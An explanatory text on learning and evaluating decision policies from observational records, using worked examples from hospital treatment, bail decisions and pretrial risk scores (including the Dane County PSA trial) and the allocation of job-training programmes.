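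Sometimes the old records contain a fact that the new policy will not have. A hospital may bar a program from using patients' income, to prevent discrimination, or a laboratory result may arrive too late for the decision. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. It is easier than the others because researchers can still use the missing fact when they learn and evaluate the policy.

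Many analysts simply delete the column first, since the policy cannot use it. This can reintroduce confounding. In the invented hospital, deleting severity makes withholding the drug look better than giving it to everyone. The correct weight for each decision is

π(a | x) / π_b(a | x, u).

The new policy in the numerator uses only the facts x that will be available. The doctors' behaviour policy in the denominator also uses u, because the doctors used it. With these weights, the hospital correctly finds that giving everyone the drug is better, even though its policy does not use severity.

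Leaving severity out of the records may still lead to more deaths. Suppose the drug raised the death rate among mild patients from 8% to 12%. The best policy using severity would treat only severe patients, and 24% of all patients would die. Without severity, the best policy would treat everyone, and 26% would die.

Kim and colleagues estimate the benefit of having the extra fact by learning one policy with it and one without it from half the records, then comparing the two on the other half. They suggest collecting the fact in future if its estimated benefit exceeds the cost of collecting it. For sensitive information such as income, a hospital might reasonably ask for stronger evidence, such as a confidence interval for the benefit that lies entirely above the cost.

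## Do bail records show that an algorithm would decide better than judges?

Judges learn things in court that never reach the file, so bail records can mislead in the same way as hospital records. But courts often assign cases by rota, so whether a defendant gets a strict or a lenient judge is close to chance. Researchers can therefore compare judges with an algorithm without assuming a limit on the influence of hidden facts. Their results suggest that many judges rank defendants' risk poorly. How much an algorithm would improve decisions is much less certain, and Kentucky and Virginia saw little lasting benefit after giving judges risk scores.

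### Outcomes exist only for the people judges release

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how bail works in many American courts. Before trial, the judge decides whether to set bail and how much. A defendant who pays goes home with a financial reason to return for trial, while one who cannot raise the money may stay in jail.

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues call the missing outcomes of jailed defendants a problem of *selective labels*, because the judge's decision determines which defendants' outcomes (labels) are recorded. Banks have the same problem with loans, since they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

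An invented example shows the danger. A court sees 200 defendants with short criminal records (type A) and 200 with longer ones (type B). Of the type A defendants, 100 have family in the courtroom, and 10% of these would miss court if released. The other 100 come alone, and 50% of them would miss court. The judge can see who has family present, but the file does not record it. The judge releases 90 of the defendants with family present and 10 of those who come alone. For type B, the judge has no useful information beyond the file and releases 100 of the 200 at random.

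| | Released by the judge | Missed court | Would miss court if all 200 were released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 100 | 14 | 60 |
| Type B | 100 | 20 | 40 |

A model trained on the released defendants gives type A a risk of 14% and type B a risk of 20%. If researchers test it on other defendants whom this judge released, both predictions will be exactly right. Following the model would therefore mean releasing everyone of type A and jailing everyone of type B. The number in jail would stay the same, and the model predicts that missed court dates would fall from 34 to 28. In fact they would rise to 60, because the judge had released only the safer half of type A, and the 14% risk applies only to that half.

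### Lenient judges, strict judges and an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It used each defendant's current charge, criminal history and age, but not race. It predicted failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk. They call this outcome "crime" for short, so "crime" in their headline figures means failure to appear.

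Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. These figures alone don't prove that releasing them was a mistake, even though it looks like one. The people whom judges jailed instead may have been even riskier, for reasons not recorded in the file.

To deal with this, the researchers used a method called *contraction*, which relies on differences between judges. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 cases by chance, so that their defendants are alike on average in both recorded and hidden facts. The lenient judge jails 100 people and the strict judge jails 250. Researchers take the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and let the algorithm jail the riskiest of them:

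| | Jailed | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 100 | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 250 | 750 | 105 |
| Lenient judge, then 150 more chosen by the algorithm | 250 | 750 | 75 |
| Lenient judge, then 60 more chosen by the algorithm | 160 | 840 | 105 |

In these invented figures, the algorithm can either match the strict judge's jailing rate with 29% fewer missed court dates, or match the strict judge's number of missed court dates while jailing 36% fewer people. The algorithm releases only people whom the lenient judge released, so nobody has to guess how they would have behaved. In New York, the algorithm was better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional defendants to jail.

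The headline estimates come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and replaces the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that this could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges had released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those released missed court. For every 100 defendants, the algorithm could therefore reduce missed court dates from about 11 to 8.5, or the number in jail from about 26 to 15.

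### What the New York estimates assume

#### Facts that only the judge sees

The simulation has to release people whom judges jailed. For their main estimates, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar files, the same assumption that fails in the invented court. To cut jailing by 41.9%, the algorithm must release at least 11 more people per 100 defendants. If these additional people missed court 20 percentage points more often than predicted, total missed court dates would rise by about a fifth.

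Later statistical work still needs this assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results when judges see facts that the algorithm does not, and it has to assume overlap and no confounding to get a single answer. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

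Contraction is safer, but it does not test the algorithm on its own. In the example, a judge who saw the defendants in court chose the first 100 people to jail. If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting dangerous defendants, their skill is counted as the algorithm's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and instead sets out formal conditions for learning from differences between judges.

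Money bail complicates both comparisons. Some released defendants returned to court partly to recover their money, so their records show how they behaved under the conditions the judge set. A policy that released the same people without bail might get different results.

#### Other things judges care about

A judge may jail someone who is likely to appear in court but has a high risk of violence. That decision would look like an error when compared with the predictions of an algorithm that considers only missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this problem and found that their simulated policy also reduced every other category of crime they examined, including violent crime. This answers the most obvious form of the objection, but no file lists everything a judge might reasonably weigh, such as the harm that a few weeks in jail would do to a teenager or a parent.

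Judges may also worry about public opinion, so their goal can differ from that of a model that counts missed court dates. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to jail high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

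#### Race

An algorithm that isn't given defendants' race can still jail more people from one group, because criminal history differs between groups and partly reflects where the police make arrests. In Kleinberg and colleagues' New York simulation, an algorithm required to release the same share of every racial group still reduced missed court dates by about 23%. By their estimates, the requirement therefore removed little of the algorithm's benefit.

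Judges' own decisions also show racial disparities that risk does not fully explain. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York, including those in jail. It attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates to judges treating defendants of equal risk differently. This unequal treatment makes it easier for an algorithm to improve on the judges, but it does not show that any particular algorithm would be fair.

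### Which judges make mistakes?

A judge who jails more people than the algorithm would may simply be more cautious. To show that the judge made a mistake, researchers need to find decisions that no consistent level of caution could explain. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) derives a test for such decisions that accounts for the possibility that judges used facts that researchers can't see.

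Suppose lenient judges release 95 of every 100 defendants of a certain type, and on average 9.5 of them miss court. Even if the other five would all have missed court, the total would be at most 14.5 in 100. A stricter judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants of the same type, and seven of them miss court. So at most 7.5 of the 30 this judge jailed, or 25%, would have missed court. If the same judge releases another type of defendant and 40% of them miss court, the judge has released a riskier group than the one in jail, and facts seen only in the courtroom cannot justify that choice.

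The test still requires an assumption about judges' goals. A judge might deliberately accept more risk from the second type of defendant, perhaps because they are younger, so researchers have to specify which characteristics may legitimately affect how much risk a judge accepts. Under his assumptions, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The true share could be higher because the test can miss mistakes that are small or scattered. His estimate is more cautious than the main claim from 2018, but it comes from the same court system, so it doesn't show that judges elsewhere make similar mistakes.

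#### Judges who overrule the score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had a risk score and could overrule its recommendation. It compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a strict judge does not look skilled just for jailing more people.

To do this, they need to know how defendants with low scores would behave if the court released all of them. They estimate this by comparing judges. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low-scoring defendants, and 12% of those released miss court or get arrested again. Another judge releases 90%, and the rate is 13%. If this trend continues, releasing all of them would give a rate of 14%. If low-scoring defendants make up three-quarters of the caseload, the algorithm could release them all with a misconduct rate of 14%.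 A judge who also releases three-quarters of defendants, but with a rate of 16%, does worse than the algorithm.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release against the algorithm's advice.

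The estimates depend on extending the line correctly, because the last few defendants whom even lenient judges jail may be much riskier than the trend implies. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended it in other ways, including one that only calculates bounds for those defendants, and when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. By law, judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is harder to defend the overrides by appealing to other goals.

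The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar files. They seem to have made better use of information that was not in the file. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and defendants' finances when setting bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

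Replacing all judges with an algorithm would therefore lose something that the best judges add. Courts would also find it difficult to decide which judges should be free to overrule the score, because skilled and less skilled judges had similar demographics and years of experience, although the skilled ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Skilled judges were as common among strict judges as among lenient ones. If the same was true in New York, unusually skilled lenient judges explain little of the contraction results there.

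Together, the studies are good evidence that many judges make avoidable mistakes in ranking defendants by risk, but weaker evidence that an algorithm would cut crime by 25% or jailing by 42%. Those figures are for a court where the algorithm decides every case under the law as it stood before 2014. New York's 2020 bail reform barred judges from setting bail or ordering detention for most defendants, so even a perfect estimate from the old records would not show how much an algorithm could improve decisions today.

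### Kentucky, Virginia and New York after judges got scores

No American state has responded to these studies by letting an algorithm make bail decisions. Courts give judges an algorithm's score or recommendation, and the judges decide what to do with it.

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. The law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, as The Intercept (2020) reports. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared, which Stevenson attributed to judges returning to their old habits. She also found that the total number of people released rose only slightly, because many of those who no longer had to post bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and new crimes increased too, she found. Kentucky therefore did not get the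 result in the New York simulation, where jailing falls sharply without an increase in crime.

Comparing a whole state before and after a reform cannot fully separate the effect of the scores from that of everything else that changed, so a later randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is especially useful. But the Kentucky reform did allow a sharper comparison, because judges received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. The economist Alex Albright used this to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. For defendants near the dividing line, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common. Camner McKay (2025) stresses in *Who decides?* that the predictions themselves had not changed.

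Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges, because they are blamed less for a released defendant's crime if they followed official advice than if they acted alone. If so, a score can change decisions without improving anyone's knowledge of risk. Off-policy evaluation cannot predict this effect from records made before the score existed, because the effect depends on how judges react to advice.

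Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies, a decision in which judges have more legitimate goals than they do in setting bail. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that, after the scores were introduced, people with higher scores got longer sentences and people with lower scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The version published in 2024 also reports no detectable reduction in imprisonment.

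Judges systematically departed from the recommendations by being lenient towards young defendants. The algorithm rated these defendants as high-risk because young people reoffend more often, but many judges regard youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they think young people are less to blame. An analyst who measures only reoffending will count this leniency as prediction errors. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' mistakes for this reason.

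Their warning applies less directly to bail, where the law often allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But judges may still weigh other considerations. If some of the apparent errors in New York were deliberate leniency, an algorithm could still reduce missed court dates, but it would do so partly by jailing people whom judges had deliberately released despite the risk.

New York City later got its own algorithm. The Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit organisation, paid the University of Chicago Crime Lab to build it, according to the acknowledgements in a later paper that Mullainathan wrote with Jens Ludwig. Judges in the city now receive release recommendations, but they can ignore them. In Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, Joanna Weill of the Data Collaborative for Justice discusses a study which found that judges more often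 ignore a recommendation to release when the defendant is Black. If so, the racial gap in release would remain even when the tool gave the same recommendation for defendants of different races.

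## What did a randomised trial of pretrial risk scores make it possible to learn?

In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received risk scores in only a randomly chosen half of cases, unlike in Kentucky and Virginia. The scores shifted some bail decisions but had no detectable effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. The trial data also let researchers compare the judge with the score itself, and look for changes to the scoring rule that would do no harm. They found a few such changes, but these depend heavily on how bad one considers a violent crime to be.

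### How the Public Safety Assessment works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system developed with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, and does not use race or gender. The points add up to a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. The points are public, and these are the ones for the violence flag:

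| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Current charge is violent, defendant is over 20 | 2 |
| Current charge is violent, defendant is 20 or younger | 3 |
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One or two earlier violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more earlier violent convictions | 2 |

Four points trigger the flag. A 30-year-old arrested for a violent offence, with another charge pending and an old conviction for theft, has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 points and is flagged.

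A second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County the main choice is between a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying anything, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit with the court to be released. The rules recommend cash bail for anyone with the violence flag, a serious violent charge or an extradition. For everyone else, they recommend a signature bond if both scores are below 5 and cash bail otherwise.

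### What changed when judges saw the scores

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court official who sets bail (a commissioner, though most of the studies say "judge") received the scores and the recommendation in a random half of first hearings and decided without them in the other half. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first field experiment of this kind.

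*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations when the commissioner saw the scores. The rules recommend cash bail for defendants with a score of 5 for new crime. Of these defendants, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the scores, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

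Outcomes hardly differed between the two groups. In the group with scores, 28% of defendants were involved in a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without. Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness either. They conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect". That is a little too strong, because the 95% margin around a difference like this would be about 4 percentage points either way with 1,891 cases, the number in the interim data.

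They offer two explanations, both as best guesses. The first is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County, where defendants with high risk scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. This is hard to judge from released defendants alone, because those with high scores also got cash bail more often, which may have encouraged them to come back. The second is that bail rarely changes what people do. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a signature bond but not under bail.

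If the second explanation is right, the trial was very unlikely to find an effect on crime. Suppose the scores changed the decision for 6 defendants in 100, and bail would affect whether one in 20 of those committed misconduct. Misconduct would then change in about 3 cases per 1,000. That is far too few for a trial of this size to detect, so even a much better score might have shown no effect.

On 3 January 2020, four years before the final report, Dane County began providing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) had announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. Commissioners still don't have to follow the recommendations, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

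### The judge, the judge with the score, and the score alone

A judge may make better decisions without any visible change in the crime rate, for example by demanding cash bail from fewer people who would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested for such improvements using the interim data, which cover 1,891 first arrests. They counted it as a mistake to give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well with a signature bond.

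Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake, because of selective labels. Random assignment makes it possible to measure the *change* in such mistakes, though. Imagine 1,000 defendants in each half of a trial:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 560 | 580 |
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 140 | 120 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 300 |

The two halves contain, on average, the same number of people who would behave well with a signature bond. With the score, the judge gave a signature bond to 20 more of them, so 20 fewer must have received cash bail needlessly. Signature bonds for people who misbehaved also fell by 20. So we know the score prevented 40 mistakes, even though we don't know how many the judge made in total. This reasoning assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

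In the real data, the judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it:

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the score | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the score | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase is probably between 2 and 10 points. The share of defendants given cash bail barely changed, at 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it, so the score mostly affected who got cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's mistakes, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

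The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, but we can still learn a good deal about that option from the records. When the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, the outcome was recorded. The outcome is missing only when the score was more lenient than the judge. In each of those cases, either the judge or the score was wrong, so the missing outcome can change the difference between their numbers of mistakes by two. These cases make up 7.4% of the total, so the difference between the two error rates is known to within a range of about 15 percentage points at most.

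The score alone made significantly more mistakes than the judge for missed court dates and violent crimes, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

The bail studies in which algorithms outperformed most judges used a different comparison, so this result does not necessarily contradict them. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. In Dane County, following the score would have meant demanding cash bail from about 36% of defendants, whereas the judge demanded it from about 25%. If both kinds of mistake count equally, whichever demands bail more often is at a large disadvantage when misconduct is rare. Only about one defendant in 20 was involved in a new violent crime, so a policy of never demanding bail would probably have beaten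 both the judge and the score on that measure. The result is good evidence against handing decisions to the PSA as it stands, but weaker evidence on whether the PSA ranks defendants better than the judge does.

### Changing a rule that never varies

If the PSA is too harsh, the county might want to change its points or thresholds. The trial's data are less suited to this than they seem, because the trial randomised only whether the judge saw the report, and fixed rules determined the report's contents. Everyone with four points on the violence scale got the flag, and no one with three points did, so the data contain no four-point defendant whose report had no flag.

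This is a complete lack of overlap, so importance sampling has no cases to weight, and more defendants would not help.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, replace the missing data with an assumption about how outcomes vary from one kind of defendant to the next. Their method has four steps:

1. Assume that the outcome function belongs to some class, such as functions that change by no more than a set amount per point.
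2. Keep only the functions in that class that agree with the records wherever the existing rule has supplied data.
3. For each candidate policy, find the remaining function that makes it look worst compared with the existing rule.
4. Choose the candidate whose worst case is best.

In symbols, the chosen policy π maximises

min over m in M of [V(π; m) − V(π₀)],

where V(π; m) is the average of u × m(π(x), x) − c(π(x)).

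Here m(a, x) is the chance of a good outcome for a person with facts x when the rule's output is a. M is the set of functions left after step 2, u is the value of a good outcome, c is the value lost by giving the output, and π₀ is the existing rule. The worst-case reasoning is the same as Kallus and Zhou's, but the uncertainty comes from extrapolation instead of hidden facts.

The existing rule is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy is at least as good as that rule, even in the worst case, as long as the true function is in the assumed class.

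#### An example with one threshold

Suppose a court phones defendants before their hearing if they have four or more risk points. These invented figures show how many then attend:

| Points | Attended without a call | Attended with a call | Worst case with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | no data | 79% |
| 2 | 83% | no data | 82% |
| 3 | 78% | no data | 85% |
| 4 | no data | 88% | |
| 5 | no data | 86% | |
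| 6 | no data | 84% | |

The court assumes that attendance with a call changes by at most 3 percentage points for each risk point. At three points, attendance with a call would then be at least 88 − 3 = 85%, which is better than the present 78%, so the court should call these people too. At two points, it could be as low as 88 − 6 = 82%, slightly below the present 83%, so the court does not call them. The threshold for a call therefore moves from four points to three.

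Calling people with two points might raise their attendance to 90%, and the method would miss that gain. The threshold also depends on the chosen limit. If the limit allowed attendance to change by more than 10 percentage points per risk point, the worst case at three points would be below 78% and the threshold would stay at four.

An early draft of the same paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example in which the action helps everyone slightly but the existing rule applies it only from level 10 upwards. Their method lowers the threshold to level 4, which raises welfare by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% under the ideal policy of treating everyone.

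The *Supplemental Appendix to “Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation”* describes simulations in which relying on a flexible fitted curve beyond the data produced policies far worse on average than the existing rule. The worst-case method improved on the existing rule on average in every setting tried.

#### Allowing for chance

The observed averages are uncertain, so Ben-Michael and colleagues keep every function that passes through a confidence band around the data, usually at the 80% level. They also use the half of cases without a report to estimate the *effect* of showing the report, and make their assumptions about that effect. This is sensible because the effect probably differs less between defendants than their crime rates do.

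The formal guarantee also includes an allowance for sampling error, and here that allowance is very large. With 1,891 cases and a further 5% chance of error, the theorem allows a loss equivalent to nearly one extra violent crime for every two defendants. As with SPIBB, the proof guarantees almost nothing at realistic sample sizes, so the case for the method depends on the worst-case reasoning and the simulations.

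### Which changes the data supported

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to each part of the PSA separately. They set the harm of a violence flag at 1, to represent extra detention, and tried different values for the harm of a violent crime.

| Part of the assessment | Supported change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the violence flag | From 4 points to 6 | A violent crime costs up to 7 times as much as a flag, or up to about 12 times under a tighter limit on how effects vary |
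| Points for the violence flag | Fewer points for violent charges and convictions | Up to 13 times, if the effects of the facts simply add up |
| Points for the violence flag, if pairs of facts can interact | None | Any cost above 1 |
| Scores for missed court dates and new crimes | None | Any cost above 2 |
| Choice between signature bond and cash bail | None | All but the lowest costs and confidence levels |

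Raising the threshold to six points would remove 95% of the flags. The data support such a large change because most flags achieved little. Among defendants with four points, seeing the report hardly affected the judge's bail decisions. Among those with five, it increased the use of cash bail by more than 30 percentage points, with no meaningful fall in violent crime. Violent crime fell only among defendants with six points, but the data included only about 15 of them, so the case for keeping even their flags is weak.

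The lack of support for other changes is not evidence that the rest of the PSA works well. Scores with six levels leave very little to extrapolate from, because some levels arise from only one combination of facts. There is also little data on the bail recommendation, since only three defendants with a new-crime score of 3 had a recommendation of cash bail under the part of the rules that the researchers tried to improve.

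### How much rests on the assumptions

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same data to set the limit on how effects vary. For the threshold, they multiplied the largest jump in the estimated effect between neighbouring point totals by a factor from 1 to 10. For reports without a flag, the largest jump was 1.6 percentage points, and it came from defendants with three points or fewer. If people with more serious records respond differently, even ten times that jump may be too small.

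The new points depend on the stronger assumption that each fact contributes separately to the effect of the report. A test found no sign of interactions among unflagged defendants (p = 0.75) but some sign of them among flagged ones (p = 0.067). A violent charge together with three earlier violent convictions always triggers the flag, so the test could not detect an interaction between those two facts in the unflagged group.

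The results also depend on statistical choices. In the early draft, which used the same 1,891 cases and 80% confidence level, the analysis no longer supported the new points once a violent crime was counted as five times as bad as a flag. After the researchers revised their methods, including how they computed the confidence bands, that limit rose to 14 times.

#### What a flag costs

The assumed costs also determine what "safe" means. Removing a flag saves 1 unit and a violent crime costs u units, so removing the flag counts as an improvement if it raises the person's chance of a violent crime by less than 1/u, or about 14 percentage points when u is 7. A policy can therefore pass as no worse than the existing rule and still lead to more violent crime. The estimates don't suggest an increase anywhere near that size, but a county that had promised its residents no rise in violent crime could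 not rely on this guarantee.

Ben-Michael and colleagues leave it to policymakers and the communities affected to decide how to weigh an assault against time in jail. As a guide, they cite a 2022 survey by Stevenson and Mayson in which half of respondents rated being assaulted as bad as spending between five days and six months in jail. An assault would then be between one-sixth and six times as bad as a month in jail, and any value in that range would support changing the flag.

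But being flagged is not the same as spending a month in jail, as Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. If a flag raised the chance of that by 30 percentage points, it would do less than a third as much harm as the month itself, and the top of the range would be 20 instead of 6. At 20, the method keeps the existing flag. Respondents to the same survey could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the data support any change.

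The appendix also reports a more direct analysis, which counts the judge's decision to demand cash bail as the harm, since that decision is what affects the defendant. For this analysis, the researchers had to extrapolate the judge's reactions as well as the defendants' behaviour, and they found no change to the violence flag that was safe at any level of confidence above zero.

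## Can records show which job seekers should get which programme?

Employment records show who found work, both among job seekers who attended a programme and among those who didn't, whereas courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Economists have used such records to estimate who gains most from training. Studies in Switzerland and Belgium suggest that caseworkers allocate places poorly, so a rule learned from these records could plausibly do better. A large Swiss trial of a system that recommended programmes found no benefit, but caseworkers largely ignored the system's recommendations.

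### Ranking by risk or by gain

Most employment offices have several programmes and too few places. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) distinguishes two ways of using predictions to allocate those places. *Profiling* predicts how people would fare without a programme and gives priority to those most likely to stay unemployed. *Targeting* predicts how each person would fare in each programme and picks the best one for them. American states have used profiling since 1994. Most rank new benefit claimants by how likely they are to use up their benefits, and refer them to services in that order until the places run out.

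The two methods can choose different people. Suppose an office has 300 job seekers and 100 places on a course:

| Group of 100 people | In work after a year without the course | In work after a year with the course | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long out of work, in poor health | 20 | 25 | +5 |
| Recent immigrants | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Experienced workers who just lost a job | 70 | 68 | −2 |

Profiling gives every place to the first group, and five more people find work. Targeting gives the places to the recent immigrants, and 20 more find work. Assigning places by lottery would help about eight more people find work on average, so profiling by risk does worse than chance in this example. Attending a course slightly lowers the experienced workers' chances of finding work because people search less while they attend, which economists call the *lock-in effect*.

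The office could also make things worse by judging caseworkers on the share of participants who find work. Caseworkers would then get the best results by sending the experienced workers on the course, because 68% of them find work, even though the course harms them.

Ranking by risk works well if the people with the worst prospects also gain the most. An office may also want to help those people first even if others would gain more. But risk alone cannot show which programme someone should attend. Suppose there is one place on a welding course and one on a computer course. Anna would gain five months of work from welding and four from computing, while Ben would gain four from welding and nothing from computing. If Anna takes welding, the better course for her, and Ben takes computing, they gain five months in total. If Anna takes computing and Ben takes welding, they gain eight.

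### Choosing a rule from trial data

One approach is to estimate every person's gain and train everyone whose gain exceeds the cost. Individual gains are hard to estimate, however, and the resulting policy may be too complicated for an office to use. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, instead start with a set of acceptable policies and choose the one with the highest estimated value. They call this *empirical welfare maximisation*. The method picks the policy π that maximises

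(1/n) Σ yᵢ 1[aᵢ = π(xᵢ)] / π_b(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where yᵢ is the outcome of person i, and 1[…] equals 1 if that person got the action the policy advises and 0 otherwise. This is ordinary importance sampling combined with a search over policies.

The set might contain every policy with a single earnings limit, or every *decision tree* of depth two, which asks at most two yes-or-no questions about each person. Staff can explain and check such policies easily. A small set also makes it less likely that a bad policy will look best by luck.

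The method has a guarantee on *regret*, the difference in value between the best policy in the set and the one chosen. If the chance of each action is known, as in a randomised trial, the average regret is at most proportional to √(v/n), where n is the number of records and v is the largest number of people whom the policies in the set can divide in every possible way into those who get the programme and those who don't. For policies that train everyone who earned less than some limit, v is 1, because no such policy can train the higher earner of two people and leave out the lower earner. Quadrupling the number of records halves the bound, and no method can guarantee a faster rate without further assumptions.

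A policy with low regret can still be unsafe, because the guarantee compares it only with other policies in the set, not with the caseworkers' decisions. If every simple policy is worse than present practice, the method will still choose one. An office that wants to do no worse than present practice has to include that practice in the comparison or test the chosen policy separately.

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied the method to an American trial of job training and job search assistance. The trial offered these services to a random two-thirds of 11,204 adults and tracked everyone's earnings for 30 months. The policies could use only a person's earnings in the previous year and years of education. The services cost an average of $774 per person offered them.

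| Policy | Share offered services | Gain per applicant after costs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $385 | −$259 to $1,028 |
| One limit on education and one on earnings | 83% | $687 | −$71 to $1,445 |
| Weighted score of education and earnings | 90% | $712 | −$107 to $1,532 |
| Flexible regression | 69% | $1,257 | none reported |

The first three intervals include zero, so the data do not show that any of these policies pays for itself. The flexible regression appears to do best, but Kitagawa and Tetenov estimated the gains from the same people they used to choose the policies, which exaggerates the gains most for flexible methods. The flexible regression also produces a patchwork of eligible and ineligible combinations of education and earnings that would be difficult to use in public policy.

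### Choosing a rule from ordinary records

Outside a trial, researchers have to estimate the chance that a caseworker would send a particular person on a course. The guarantee then usually becomes weaker, because errors in these estimates add to the regret. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, restore the faster rate by giving each person a doubly robust score. For someone who got training, the score is

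Γᵢ = μ̂₁(xᵢ) − μ̂₀(xᵢ) + [yᵢ − μ̂₁(xᵢ)] / ê(xᵢ),

where μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without training, and ê is the estimated chance of getting it. For someone who did not get training, the last term is −[yᵢ − μ̂₀(xᵢ)] / (1 − ê(xᵢ)). The method chooses the policy for which the people it would train have the highest total score, after subtracting costs.

Suppose a model predicts that a woman will work six months of the next year with training and four without. She had a one-in-four chance of getting training, got it, and worked eight months. Her score is 6 − 4 + (8 − 6) / 0.25 = 10 months. This score is far too noisy to be useful for her alone, but averages over many similar people can be accurate.

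The guarantee applies only in large samples and requires overlap and either no confounding or a valid instrumental variable. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of this literature, describes these conditions as the main difference from Kitagawa and Tetenov, who assume random assignment with known probabilities.

Athey and Wager tested their method on GAIN, a Californian welfare-to-work programme. Four counties had assigned 19,170 people at random, but the chance of getting the programme ranged from 50% to 86% between counties, and incomes differed too. Leaving out the county therefore creates confounding, and including it gives the correct estimate for comparison. Without the county, the raw comparison suggested that GAIN raised quarterly income by $208. Adjusting for the recorded facts about each person reduced this to $141, close to the $146 from the randomised comparison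 that accounted for county.

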